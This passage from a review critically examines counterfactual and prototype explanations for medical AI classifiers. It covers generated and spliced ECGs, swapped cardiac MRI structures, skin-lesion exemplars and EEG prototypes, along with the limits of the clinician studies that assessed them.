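Changing an ECG's latent numbers to raise or lower a model's prediction leaves the features that don't affect the prediction unchanged only if separate latent numbers control them. If one latent number controls both the height of the T wave and the width of the QRS complex, changing it will change both, even if the model uses only the T wave.

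### Taller T waves and missing P waves

GCX produced most of the expected signs. When the predicted potassium rose, the T waves became taller, the PR interval longer and the QRS complex wider. When the predicted potassium fell, the T waves became flatter, the P waves taller and the ST segment lower, and U waves (small bumps after the T wave) became prominent. In one example, as the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.01 to 0.92, the P waves disappeared and the rhythm became irregular.

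The preprint's main text reports that these changes were statistically significant, and an abstract of the study, *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives P < .01 for all of them. Neither reports how large the changes were. The CoFE paper does report average changes, for 1,000 ECGs altered to raise the output of its own two models.

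| Model | Measurement | Original ECGs | Altered ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | Height of the T wave | 0.18 mV | 0.58 mV |
| Potassium | Width of the QRS complex | 96 ms | 122 ms |
| Atrial fibrillation | Height of the P wave | 0.09 mV | 0.04 mV |
| Atrial fibrillation | Variability of the RR interval | 46 ms | 85 ms |

On standard ECG paper, the T wave would grow from about 2 mm to 6 mm, which a doctor would notice immediately. The QRS complex would widen by less than 1 mm.

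Some known signs of high potassium, including slow heart rhythms, did not appear in the GCX traces. The potassium model may not use these signs, or the generator may have been trained on too few examples to draw them, much as the retinal diffusion model did poorly with advanced disease. Jang and colleagues suggest that more varied data and a better model might help.

### Agreement with the textbook

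The six models that estimate a single measurement provide the weakest evidence, because a hospital would want to explain models whose predictions it doesn't already understand. If a model estimates the height of the T wave accurately, an ECG generated to raise its output should have a taller T wave. The test was still worth running, because a failure would have exposed a serious problem, such as adversarial changes too small to see.

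Statistical significance adds little, because with enough ECGs even a change too small for a doctor to see can be significant. Suppose a generator lengthens the PR interval by an average of 1 ms across 1,000 ECGs, with a standard deviation of 10 ms. No doctor could see a difference of 1 ms on paper, but the standard error is 10/√1,000, or 0.32 ms, so the change is more than three standard errors from zero and P is about .002.

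A more demanding test would measure all six features in every altered ECG. If raising the T-wave model's output also widened the QRS complex, the generator would probably be linking QRS width to the T wave. A wider QRS complex in the potassium traces would then be weak evidence that the potassium model uses QRS width.

The potassium result is more informative because that model learned from blood tests rather than measurements of the waves. Reassuringly, raising its output produces tall T waves instead of, say, electrical interference. However, the generator learned from real patients, in whom tall T waves, wide QRS complexes and long PR intervals can occur together, so it could reproduce the whole textbook pattern even if the model responds to only one of these signs.

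Jang and Jo (2026) interpret the PR interval differently in *ExECG*, which presents open-source software for applying several explanation methods to the same ECG model. In their potassium example, the PR interval was longer in the counterfactual, but the attribution maps did not reveal this change. They conclude that the counterfactual provided information that was missing from the attribution maps. But the maps may have been right, if the model did not use the PR interval and the generator changed it along with the T wave.

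The GCX study gives another reason to doubt findings about the PR interval, which lengthened both when the predicted potassium rose and when it fell. Jang and colleagues consider both changes consistent with medical knowledge, and they may be right. But the potassium analysis compared each altered ECG with the original, so a generator that slightly lengthened the PR interval in every ECG it rebuilt would produce the same result. Comparing the two altered versions with each other, as DeGrave and colleagues did with skin lesions, would cancel out a distortion common to both.

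Checking against textbooks also doesn't help when a model has found something new. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, trained a model on Swedish ECGs linked to death certificates. Of the 2.2% of ECGs it rated highest risk, 7.0% were followed by sudden cardiac death within a year. The researchers paired the model with a generator to find a visible waveform sign that, to their knowledge, nobody had described before. Their main evidence for the sign is that it predicts sudden death, which other researchers can check in real ECGs without the generator.

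### A fault in the model or in the generator?

In one ExECG example, the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The P waves shrank, as expected, but the waveform also became irregular in ways that Jang and Jo say are not directly attributable to the disease. The figure's caption mentions only irregular RR intervals, which it calls characteristic of atrial fibrillation. The 2024 preprint had counted beat-to-beat changes in QRS shape as part of the disease's "irregularly irregular" pattern, although doctors normally use that phrase for the timing of the beats.

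If the model treats uneven waveforms as a sign of atrial fibrillation, it may give false alarms for patients whose muscles tremble during the recording. If the generator added the unevenness by accident, the model may be fine. The altered ECG looks the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which is true without running the model on other versions of the trace.

ECGs are well suited to such tests because flattening a P wave or moving a heartbeat slightly earlier is much easier than removing a shadow from an X-ray. The table shows possible results for an invented patient.

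| Trace given to the model | Predicted probability of atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|
| Original ECG | 0.01 |
| Original, rebuilt by the generator with no intended change | 0.01 |
| ECG generated to raise the prediction | 0.77 |
| Original with only the P waves flattened | 0.30 |
| Original with only the timing of the beats made irregular | 0.40 |
| Original with only the shapes of the beats made uneven | 0.02 |

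Here the model responds to the P waves and the timing, as a cardiologist would, and the uneven shapes probably come from the generator. If the last value were 0.50 instead, the problem would be in the model. A feature might also matter only in combination with others, so a further test could add uneven shapes to a trace that already has flattened P waves. A sudden jump where the edited stretch begins could itself affect the prediction, so the edits need to be made carefully.

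The second row checks whether the generator changes the prediction just by copying the ECG. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) trained networks on real heartbeats to predict age, sex and death within five years, then tested them on the same kind of heartbeats rebuilt by a variational autoencoder. Performance fell by about 9% on average. The rebuilt heartbeats looked very similar to the originals but lacked rare or subtle details that the networks had used. StyleGAN2 may lose different details, but it can't show a doctor any feature it doesn't reproduce.

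Jang and colleagues acknowledge that GCX may generate patterns that don't exist in real patients, and that its traces may contradict medical knowledge if the model relies on artefacts in its data. They therefore consider GCX most useful for well-trained models, but this would exclude the models that most need checking.

### No clinicians have tested the traces

The papers on GCX, CoFE and ExECG report no tests with clinicians. The CoFE paper proposes a workflow in which a doctor uploads an ECG, receives a prediction and compares the original with an altered trace, using sliders to control the strength of the change. The paper says that the familiar layout reduces mental effort and increases clinicians' trust, but it reports no measurements of either.

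The researchers also have a commercial interest in this trust. One author on the GCX preprint founded Medical AI, a South Korean company, and has a stake in it, and the other six are employees. The CoFE and ExECG papers list the same company as their authors' affiliation. GCX's software for measuring ECG features is proprietary, which makes the study harder to reproduce, but the ExECG code is public and includes a generator that other teams can test.

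Experience with attributions suggests that an appealing display may have little effect on how clinicians manage patients. According to the review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, clinicians found heatmaps and similar displays "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, but rarely changed their management because of them.

Jang and colleagues also propose using GCX to generate a "healthy state" ECG. Doctors often compare a sick patient's ECG with an earlier one, and the generated ECG could serve as a baseline. But if a patient has had a wide QRS complex for ten years, an old ECG would show it, while a generated healthy one might not. The doctor could then mistake a longstanding abnormality for a new one.

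### Building the prediction from generated factors

FactorECG, a Dutch method from 2022, makes its predictions from the generator's latent numbers, so there is no separate black box to explain. Its developers reduced each of 1.1 million ECGs to one typical heartbeat per lead, then trained a variational autoencoder on these heartbeats. The autoencoder had 32 latent numbers, called factors, but needed only 21 to rebuild the heartbeats.

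To show what a factor means, the software varies it from −5 to 5, keeps the others at zero and draws the resulting heartbeats. One factor has a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate, and another has a correlation of 0.62 with the PR interval. The same 21 pictures are used for every patient and diagnosis. For common ECG diagnoses, a logistic regression gives each factor a weight, so a doctor can see which waveform changes raise the probability of a diagnosis and by how much.

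The method also exposed a possible problem with a model that detects weak pumping of the heart. A raised ST segment increased the prediction, probably because the hospital's data included patients having a heart attack. Such patients would rarely attend a routine screening, so the model might perform worse there.

In its developers' tests, FactorECG was almost as accurate as an ordinary neural network. For common diagnoses, it ranked a patient with the condition above one without it 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the network. For death within a year, the figures were 76% and 75%. But the network was also given only the typical heartbeat, so the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy that both methods lost by discarding the rest of the recording. The models for weak pumping and death also combined the factors through many decision trees, so explaining their predictions required an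 attribution method.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues measured the losses separately, using a newer autoencoder with 80 informative factors.

| Model | Average error in predicting age | Ranked a patient who died within five years above one who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, full recording | 7.5 years | 87% |
| Neural network, typical heartbeat | 7.6 years | 84% |
| Neural network, rebuilt heartbeat | 8.3 years | 81% |
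| Linear model, 80 factors | 10.0 years | 76% |

The average error in predicting age rose by 2.5 years from the first model to the last. Most of that increase came from the last step, which replaced the neural network with a simple formula. For these tasks, the formula was easier to explain but considerably less accurate. A typical heartbeat also can't show the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation, which GCX and CoFE can show because they generate several seconds of the trace.

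### Marking the patient's own ECG

In *Interpretable ECG Analysis for Myocardial Infarction Detection through Counterfactuals* (2023), Tanyel, Atmaca and colleagues asked doctors to assess explanations produced without generating any waveforms. Their classifier distinguishes heart attacks from normal ECGs using measurements rather than the raw trace. Software finds the peaks of each heartbeat and calculates 194 measurements, such as the height of the R wave in each lead. The researchers kept the 20 most useful, and clinicians added four T-wave measurements to help distinguish heart attacks in different parts of the heart.

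For each heartbeat, DiCE searches for changes to these measurements that would flip the prediction. The software then marks the corresponding points on the patient's real ECG, emphasizing measurements that DiCE changed more often. In a sample of heart-attack beats, DiCE could change only five measurements, and it changed T-wave height in lead II in 66 of 135 counterfactuals.

Two cardiologists assessed the marked ECGs of 51 patients. The researchers excluded five, four because of extra heartbeats and one because of severe interference. The rest fell into three groups. The last column shows how well the marks agreed with the doctors' blind reading of the ECG.

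| Ease of interpretation | Number of ECGs | Average validity score, out of 25 | Agreement with blind reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 23.3 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 14 | 20.3 | 0.57 |
| Low | 15 | 11.2 | 0.22 |

Tanyel and colleagues considered the 31 ECGs in the first two groups acceptable, or 61% of the original 51. The ratings show that the marks often fell where a cardiologist would look, but the study did not test whether the marks improved diagnosis. Ratings would also be higher for a classifier that uses the same evidence as a cardiologist, so a low rating could mean that the explanation was accurate but the classifier was bad.

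However, many of the ECGs with low ratings were rated low simply because the software had misidentified a peak. A cardiologist can see when a T wave label is in the wrong place, but an artefact in a generated ECG is harder to spot because it may look like part of a real heartbeat.

Marking the original ECG can also hide impossible counterfactuals. The classifier's inputs include the heights of the S wave (the downward wave after the R peak) and the T wave in lead V1, and the difference between them. If S is −1.0 mV and T is 0.2 mV, the difference is −1.2 mV. DiCE could change S to −0.5 mV and leave the other two values alone, although the difference would then have to be −0.7 mV. No heartbeat could have all three values, but the cardiologist would see only a mark on the S wave.

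## Cardiac scans and ECGs altered with other patients' data

A generative model can produce a heartbeat that no patient has ever had. Developers can avoid this by replacing part of a patient's scan or ECG with the matching part from another patient, as CoMTE did with ward measurements. Every part then comes from a real person, but the parts may be inconsistent with each other.

### Swapping heart structures in an MRI scan

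*MiMICRI* (2024) describes software that lets medical experts choose which part of the heart in a scan to replace with another patient's. Its developers demonstrated it on a classifier that predicts high blood pressure from cardiac MRI scans, each a video of 50 frames. They trained the classifier on scans of 18,434 UK Biobank participants and tested it on 4,609 others. The classifier was right 87% of the time but ranked a patient with high blood pressure above one without it only 65% of the time, so the software was explaining a rather weak classifier.

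The software works in four steps:

1. A segmentation program outlines three structures in every frame: the left cavity (the space inside the heart's main pumping chamber), the muscular wall around it, and the right cavity.
2. The user picks a patient's scan, the structures to replace, and donors with the opposite prediction. The user can narrow the donors by age and other characteristics.
3. A method called MorphMix removes the chosen structures from the patient's scan, lines up their centres with those of the donor's structures, and copies the donor's pixels outwards from there. The rest of the scan stays the same.
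4. The classifier scores the recombined scan.

The developers took 100 scans, 21 of which the classifier had labelled as high blood pressure. They paired each of the 21 with each of the other 79 and recombined every pair in both directions, using every combination of structures. This gave 23,226 recombined scans, or 3,318 for each row of the table.

| Structures replaced | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
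| Left cavity | 15.7% |
| Left wall | 0% |
| Right cavity | 14.9% |
| Both cavities | 14.2% |
| Left cavity and left wall | 19.3% |
| Left wall and right cavity | 23.0% |
| All three | 23.6% |

The developers conclude that the classifier has learned real links between the heart and blood pressure, because replacing more structures generally changed more predictions. But replacing all three left the prediction unchanged more than three quarters of the time, so the classifier may depend heavily on the rest of the image. A cardiologist who tried the software raised this possibility when he said he hoped the model wasn't using abdominal fat, because then it wouldn't matter which heart was in the image.

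The zero for the left wall is surprising, since doctors look for a thickened wall when they assess high blood pressure. The cardiologist explained that the wall and the cavity border each other, so one can't change without the other. That explains why the altered scan is anatomically impossible, but an impossible scan can still change a prediction. The software may instead have copied little or nothing. The wall is roughly a ring, so its centre lies in the cavity, and copying that starts there might never reach the wall. Comparing the recombined scans with the originals would show how much was copied.

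### An expert's objection

The cardiologist, who had treated children for nine years, and a data scientist assessed the software in three online meetings of about an hour each. The data scientist had worked on brain imaging for eight years and had recently started working on the heart.

The data scientist found the software less technically demanding than the heatmap tools he had used. He valued the recombined scans that did not change the prediction, because they help show what the classifier ignores. He thought the demographic filters might be unnecessary if the classifier never received demographic data. The cardiologist considered them essential, because a donor who is much older or heavier than the patient differs in more than the heart.

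The cardiologist's main objection was that some of the results were "not what a real person looks like". In one scan, the right ventricle had a double wall. The developers had checked a sample of recombined scans by running the segmentation program on them, and it had found the structures with little trouble. He pointed out that a double wall might not affect that program but would probably affect a model that analyses the whole image.

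This weakens the developers' argument that any change in the prediction must come from the replaced structure, because it could also come from the join. They could test this by taking structures from donors with the same prediction as the patient. If the prediction changed about as often as with the original donors, the classifier would probably be reacting to the join or to ordinary differences between hearts.

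The developers warn against ever presenting the recombined images as real MRI scans and against treating the result for the left wall as a medical finding. The meetings showed that the two experts could use the software to reason about the classifier, but did not measure whether they understood it correctly.

### Borrowed leads in a 12-lead ECG

*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) adapts CoMTE to explain an existing neural network that detects six heart conditions. When the network labels a patient's ECG abnormal, UniCoMTE searches a collection of 345,779 recordings for similar ECGs, called donors, that the network has correctly labelled normal. It uses an index called a KD-tree to avoid comparing the patient's ECG with every recording. UniCoMTE then looks for a small set of segments from a donor's leads that makes the network predict "normal" when copied into the patient's ECG.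 It tries random changes to the set and keeps those that bring it closer to this goal. If this fails, it adds segments one at a time, as CoMTE does.

For 149 test ECGs that the network classified as abnormal, UniCoMTE replaced an average of 2.93 segments. Li and colleagues conclude that its explanations are easier to understand than those of two attribution methods, one of which scores thousands of points. However, each segment counts as one feature regardless of its length. Each lead contains 4,096 values, so replacing three segments could change about 12,000 values if each covered a full lead.

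They also took the segments that corrected one false alarm and made the same replacements in other normal ECGs with the same wrong label. This corrected 43% to 58% of them, depending on the condition, although one of the six groups had only eight ECGs. They take this as evidence that the network repeats the same mistake. But replacing any two or three leads with a healthy donor's might correct many false alarms, and they did not test randomly chosen leads.

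Seven clinicians specialising in cardiology then rated the altered traces from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average was 3.69. Right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's wiring, scored highest at 4.04, and an abnormally slow heartbeat scored lowest at 3.11. (The paper gives the number of ECGs as both 47 and 60, and thanks nine clinicians for taking part, one of them a co-author.)

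The ratings measured whether the explanation made the diagnostic criteria for the disease more apparent, which a good textbook illustration would also do. The researchers chose only ECGs that the network classified correctly, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the traces help doctors notice the network's mistakes.

Most of the clinicians who rated them considered four of the traces misleading. One contained flat or distorted stretches from a faulty donor recording, although the researchers had already removed 821 recordings with almost no signal. Another corrected a conduction fault but introduced a different one. The other two were meant to correct a slow heartbeat but still showed a rate of about 50 beats per minute. The clinicians were right that this isn't normal, but if the network classified those traces as normal, they revealed something odd about how it processes heart rate.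 Li and colleagues suspect inconsistent labels in the training data, which an engineer would want to know about.

Borrowing individual leads can also produce a physically impossible ECG, an error that is harder to see. Leads I, II and III measure voltages between the same three points on the body, so lead II always equals lead I plus lead III. Suppose a patient's values at one moment are 0.6 mV in lead I, 0.4 mV in lead III and therefore 1.0 mV in lead II. Replacing only lead II with a donor's value of 0.7 mV would break this rule, because leads I and III still add up to 1.0 mV. Li and colleagues suggest adding physiological constraints in future work.

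### Lining up the heartbeats

When part of an ECG is replaced with another patient's, the timing of the heartbeats also has to match. Suppose a patient's heart beats once a second, with R peaks at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and a donor's beats every 0.75 seconds, with peaks at 0.2, 0.95, 1.7, 2.45 and 3.2 seconds. Replacing the patient's trace from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds with the donor's gives peaks at 0, 0.95, 1.7, 2.45 and 3 seconds, separated by gaps of 0.95, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55 seconds. The combined trace is irregular even though both people have a regular rhythm, and a doctor could take this for a sign of atrial fibrillation.

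Andres (2021), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations for Electrocardiography Classification with Native Guide*, encountered this problem in a bachelor's thesis. Native Guide, which pastes in a stretch of the most similar series from another class, produced implausible ECGs until Andres added three steps:

1. Rescale both ECGs so that their values run from 0 to 1.
2. Stretch or squeeze the donor's ECG until its R peaks are as far apart as the patient's.
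3. Slide one ECG along the other until the peaks coincide.

The second step can itself create an abnormality. Stretching the donor's beats from 0.75 seconds to one second makes every part of them a third longer. A normal PR interval of 160 ms becomes 213 ms, which is above the 200 ms threshold for diagnosing a conduction delay. Andres found that alignment changed the classifier's prediction for the ECGs of 129 of 2,112 donors, or about 6%.

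*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* aligns the donor's ECG with the patient's by stretching each of the donor's beats separately. Alignment reduced the share of altered ECGs that received the intended prediction from 100% to 81%, and to only 13% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The aligned version still replaced 78% of the signal on average. Andres likewise found that many altered ECGs were almost copies of the aligned donor's. Such ECGs give a doctor little idea of which part of the patient's own ECG mattered.

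Andres showed the results to two cardiologists from one German clinic. Each looked at four ECGs, two of which were the same for both, and Andres had chosen examples that seemed well aligned. Both thought the altered traces looked like real ECGs. One found all of them plausible and useful, and praised how they were overlaid on the patient's trace. The other was put off by predictions he considered wrong and saw little use for some of the explanations. He wanted only subtle changes, just enough to cross the line between healthy and diseased. Both cardiologists also thought that some of the dataset's labels were wrong, particularly for heart attacks, a problem that choosing different donors would not fix because the classifier was trained on those labels.

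### Keeping the criteria separate

*Multi-SpaCE* (Refoyo and Luengo, 2025) keeps its goals separate during the search instead of combining them into one weighted score, as CF-VAE and many other methods do. It has a switch for every time point in every series, rather than one per series as in CoMTE. Each switch selects either the patient's value or the donor's, and a full set of switches is called a mask.

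The search starts with 100 random masks. In each of 100 rounds, it combines masks and lengthens, shortens or removes the borrowed stretches, then keeps the best results. It gives each mask four scores:

- the classifier's probability for the target class;
- the share of values replaced;
- the number of separate stretches;
- how much worse an autoencoder rebuilds the altered series than the original, as a measure of implausibility.

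If a mask doesn't change the prediction, the search subtracts 100 from all four of its scores. This is far more than a mask could gain on any of them, so an invalid mask always ranks below a valid one.

The invented masks below all change the prediction and give the target class the same probability.

| Mask | Values replaced | Separate stretches | Added autoencoder error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 6 | 0.2 |
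| B | 20% | 3 | 0.2 |
| C | 25% | 4 | 0.3 |

The search drops C because B is better in every column. It keeps both A and B because A replaces less of the series and B has fewer stretches to look at. The user then chooses between them, so the measures still have to be weighted at the end. Refoyo and Luengo had to set weights themselves to pick one result per case for their comparison with other methods. On ten datasets with several series each, none of them ECGs, Multi-SpaCE always changed the prediction, while CoMTE did so in 90% to 100% of cases.

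*Counterfactual Explanations for Myocardial Infarction Classification from ECG Signals*, a 2026 conference abstract by Refoyo, Calderón and Luengo, reports preliminary results for a heart-attack classifier with 95% accuracy. Every altered ECG changed the prediction, usually with changes in three to five places. The abstract describes the average plausibility score of 0.62 as good but doesn't state whether higher or lower scores are better. In the 2025 paper, a similar score measured implausibility and was ideally close to 0. The abstract reports no assessment by cardiologists.

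The search design also affects whether the ECG leads are consistent with each other. In the 2025 paper, the first 75 rounds switch all the series together. On an ECG, all 12 leads would then come from the same person at any given moment, so lead II would still equal lead I plus lead III. The last 25 rounds remove stretches from single series to reduce the number of changes, which can break that relationship. The autoencoder may penalise the mismatch, but only if it has learned how the leads relate.

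Splicing lets researchers trace an odd waveform to its source, as Li and colleagues did with the flat stretches. Researchers could not do this with the irregular waveforms that a generator added in Jang and Jo's atrial fibrillation example. But a generator that generates all the leads at once can learn how they fit together. Simple splicing ignores this, and any mismatch can mislead the classifier, which was not trained on such ECGs. Borrowing whole heartbeats across all 12 leads would probably be the safest compromise, although it replaces more of the patient's data.

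### The donor's privacy

A waveform that researchers can trace to a real person is also part of that person's medical record. Andres notes that ECGs count as personal data because they can identify people. Even with the name removed, someone who has another ECG from the same donor may be able to identify them by comparing the two. Alignment and rescaling change the waveform's timing and height but leave much of its shape intact.

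The risk depends partly on how much of the donor's data the doctor sees. An ECG with two borrowed leads reveals less about the donor than one that is almost entirely the donor's. MiMICRI's published code and screenshots leave out the original scans, but users of the software can browse donors' scans and filter them by personal characteristics. These methods also need the donors' records wherever they run, so a company selling such a tool to a hospital might have to supply other patients' data with it.

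*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* treats traceability as an advantage, because an auditor can check that a waveform came from a real patient. Its method uses only 27 donor recordings, chosen in advance to represent the different diagnoses. A hospital could realistically ask 27 people for permission to show their ECGs to doctors, but could not do so for the hundreds of thousands of recordings that UniCoMTE searches. However, a smaller pool contains fewer close matches, so the borrowed heartbeats may fit the patient less well.

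## Typical and contrasting examples of skin lesions and ECGs

Each of those 27 recordings is a prototype, meaning it represents a group of similar ECGs with the same diagnosis. A prototype shows what kind of patient the classifier groups a given patient with, whereas a counterfactual shows what would change the classifier's prediction for that patient.

The invented vasopressor model did not flag a patient with a systolic pressure of 110 and a heart rate of 90. A prototype of the patients it doesn't flag might have a pressure of 125, a heart rate of 75 and a predicted probability of 0.10. The prototype shows the doctor what a typical unflagged patient looks like, but not that a drop of 5 in the first patient's pressure would be enough for a flag. If the doctor thinks the two patients have little in common, the doctor has reason to question the prediction.

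### Retrieved, averaged and generated prototypes

The simplest prototype is a real record retrieved from a database. It comes with a diagnosis that someone made without the classifier's help.

Developers can also average a group of records, but the average may not resemble any of them. Suppose two heartbeats each have an R peak of 1 mV lasting 20 ms, and one peak comes 40 ms later than the other. Their average has two peaks of 0.5 mV, though each heartbeat has only one. The medoid, which is the member of the group with the smallest total distance to the others, avoids this problem because it is always a real record.

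A generated prototype can resemble the patient's case more closely than any record in the database, and doctors don't have to see another patient's data. But no biopsy can confirm that a generated image shows a melanoma. In the method described next, the classifier's label is the only basis for calling it one.

### Generating a lesion's neighbours

*Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) applies a method called ABELE to skin photographs. ABELE generates exemplars, which receive the same prediction as the patient's lesion, and counter-exemplars, which receive a different one. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, give the fullest account of how it works:

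1. An adversarial autoencoder turns the photograph into 256 latent numbers. Unlike a GAN's, its discriminator judges these numbers instead of the finished image.
2. A genetic algorithm creates a set of similar codes, some with the same prediction as the patient's lesion and some with a different one.
3. The decoder turns each code into an image, and the classifier labels it.
4. ABELE fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the latent numbers.
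5. ABELE generates exemplars that satisfy the tree's rule for the patient's class. As a counter-exemplar, it picks an image that is close to the patient's lesion in the latent space but that the classifier confidently assigns to another class.

The classifier distinguishes eight kinds of lesion and recognises, on average, 83.8% of the cases of each kind. For one mole, it labelled 41 of the 100 generated neighbours as moles, 26 as benign keratosis, 18 as basal cell carcinoma and the other 15 as two further conditions. These counts don't measure how likely the prediction is to be wrong, because the genetic algorithm is designed to find neighbours with different predictions.

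Under the tree's rule, latent number 7 had to be −1.01 or lower for the prediction to change to basal cell carcinoma. No doctor could use this rule, since latent number 7 has no known medical meaning, so the software instead shows four exemplar images, a counter-exemplar and a heatmap.

The heatmap gives each pixel the median difference between the patient's photograph and the exemplars. To test it, Metta and colleagues removed the most important pixels first and measured how quickly the predicted probability fell. ABELE's maps averaged 0.46 on 200 images, compared with 0.74 for LIME, where lower is better. This is some evidence that the heatmap is faithful, but the experiment didn't test whether a doctor would draw the right conclusion from the exemplars.

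The autoencoder was hard to train because early versions produced nearly identical images, which would have given very different patients much the same exemplars. The researchers reduced the problem partly by starting with images of 7 by 7 pixels and doubling the size until they reached 224 by 224. Even then, the reconstruction error was three times as large for the rarest type of lesion as for the most common. The exemplars may therefore be least accurate for rare lesions, which are the ones doctors know least well.

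### A survey with one wrong prediction

Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, first reported the survey that the 2024 paper also describes. It had 156 participants, about 40 of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. Each of its ten questions had four parts:

1. Participants saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses.
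2. They saw another lesion with the classifier's prediction and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. They rated their confidence again after seeing ABELE's explanation.
4. They rated how much the examples had helped and how far they trusted them.

In the first part, people with medical training were right 91% of the time and the others 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Metta and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations help, at least for experts. But nobody did the task without an explanation, so the experts may have recognised the lesions on their own. The others could have matched the lesion to whichever pair of images it resembled more, without learning what distinguishes the two diagnoses.

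Participants' average confidence in the predictions rose from 68 to 77 after they saw the explanations. The largest increase, reported as 21.95%, was for the sixth question, the only one the classifier got wrong. Participants had been least confident in this prediction beforehand, at 53, so the explanation reduced their justified doubt.

ABELE's design makes this likely, because its exemplars are always images that receive the same prediction as the patient's. If the classifier mistakes a harmless lesion for a melanoma, ABELE will generate more lesions that the classifier labels as melanomas, and they may well look like the patient's. Exemplars may therefore look like evidence that the classifier is right even when it is wrong.

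Medical experts lost more confidence after the mistake than the group as a whole. Across all participants, confidence in the explanations averaged 69 on the first five questions, 60 on the one with the wrong prediction and 67 on the last four. For the experts, the averages were 78, 56 and 64. Nobody had told them about the mistake, so they probably noticed it themselves and became more cautious. But the last four predictions were all correct, so some of this caution was misplaced. The questions also showed different lesions, and the last four may just have been less convincing.

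Both experts and non-experts found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars. The researchers suggest this is because there were eight possible diagnoses. A counter-exemplar rules out at most one of the seven alternatives, and that may not be the one the doctor is considering.

### Choosing 27 typical ECGs

*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* instead uses prototypes to create counterfactuals, by copying parts of a typical ECG for another diagnosis into the patient's own ECG.

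To find typical ECGs, the researchers kept 947 of 2,198 recordings, those that had only one diagnosis and that the classifier labelled correctly. They compared the ECGs within each diagnosis using dynamic time warping, which can stretch one series in time to match another. For example, the series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 differ at two points when compared position by position, but dynamic time warping matches peak to peak and zeros to zeros, so the distance is 0. They then grouped similar ECGs into clusters and took the medoid of each.

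The dynamic time warping distance is useful when patients' hearts beat at different rates, but it can hide timing differences that matter to a cardiologist. When a PR interval lengthens, most of the added time is a flat stretch, and dynamic time warping can match a long flat stretch to a short one while adding almost nothing to the distance. An ECG with a conduction delay could therefore count as very similar to one without it.

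The method also scores values with SHAP, an attribution technique based on game theory. It then keeps the 10% of values with the highest scores and calculates how far each can vary without changing the prediction. According to the paper, the resulting ranges guide the clustering, although its formulas compare whole ECGs.

To choose which parts of the patient's ECG to change, the software measures the gap between that ECG and the prototype at every point, counting gaps near R peaks double. It copies in the prototype's values where the gaps are largest, starting with about 10% of the trace and copying more if the classifier doesn't return the intended diagnosis. It discards changes shorter than a tenth of a second. SHAP doesn't determine which parts change, although the paper's subtitle calls the counterfactuals "SHAP-driven". A stretch can therefore change because the two patients' ECGs differ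 there, even if it has no effect on the classifier's output.

Without alignment, the classifier would always give the intended diagnosis, because the software could keep copying until it had reproduced the prototype, which the classifier labelled correctly. With alignment, success depended heavily on the diagnosis.

| Intended diagnosis | ECGs to choose from | Prototypes | Received the intended diagnosis | Share of values changed |
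|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 160 | 7 | 99% | 70% |
| Conduction disturbance | 156 | 5 | 80% | 78% |
| Normal | 377 | 6 | 68% | 91% |
| Abnormal ST segment or T wave | 231 | 6 | 65% | 82% |
| Hypertrophy | 23 | 3 | 13% | 83% |

The researchers attribute low validity to a shortage of suitable ECGs. That could explain the hypertrophy result, but the normal group had much lower validity than the heart-attack group despite having more than twice as many ECGs. Another possibility is that the classifier tends to label distorted ECGs as heart attacks. Stretching normal ECGs in the same way and running the classifier on them would test this.

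When the researchers added random noise to the aligned ECGs, the prediction stayed the same 99.5% of the time, but this was an easy test because the noise was at most 5% of the trace's standard deviation. They also report that alignment raised "temporal stability" from 0.53 to 0.76, and conclude that the counterfactuals stay valid after small shifts in time. But the formula only compares each altered ECG with a shifted copy of itself and doesn't use the classifier's prediction. A smoother trace would therefore score higher even if the shift changed the prediction.

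Three ECG practitioners, with three to more than 40 years of experience, reviewed the displays in interviews. All preferred seeing one counterfactual with the important regions highlighted over seeing several overlaid on the same trace. One said that a simple mark for "important" was enough in everyday practice, but that researchers might want detailed scores. This practitioner also suggested showing a single representative heartbeat on general wards, a brief reason for the abnormal result in emergency departments, and several alternatives in specialist clinics. The interviews did not measure whether the displays improved diagnosis.

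### Real prototypes and EEG accuracy

The evidence about diagnosis is stronger for real prototypes. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. It sorts intensive care recordings into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns, and everything else.

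The prototypes are part of this classifier. It turns a new EEG into a vector of 1,275 latent numbers, measures the angle between this vector and that of each prototype, and calculates its prediction from the angles. Every prototype is a real recording labelled by at least 20 raters. Some prototypes represent patterns between two classes. The ECG method excluded such cases by keeping only recordings with a single diagnosis.

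Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 EEGs twice, two weeks apart. Half had the classifier's help the first time, and the other half had it the second time. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight improved significantly.

This doesn't show that the prototypes helped, because participants also saw a bar chart of the classifier's predictions. Someone who ignored the prototype and always chose the tallest bar would have been as accurate as the classifier. A third condition with only the bar chart would have separated the two effects. The researchers had also chosen EEGs on which experts largely agreed, so the classifier may have done better on them than it would on EEGs from a typical ward.

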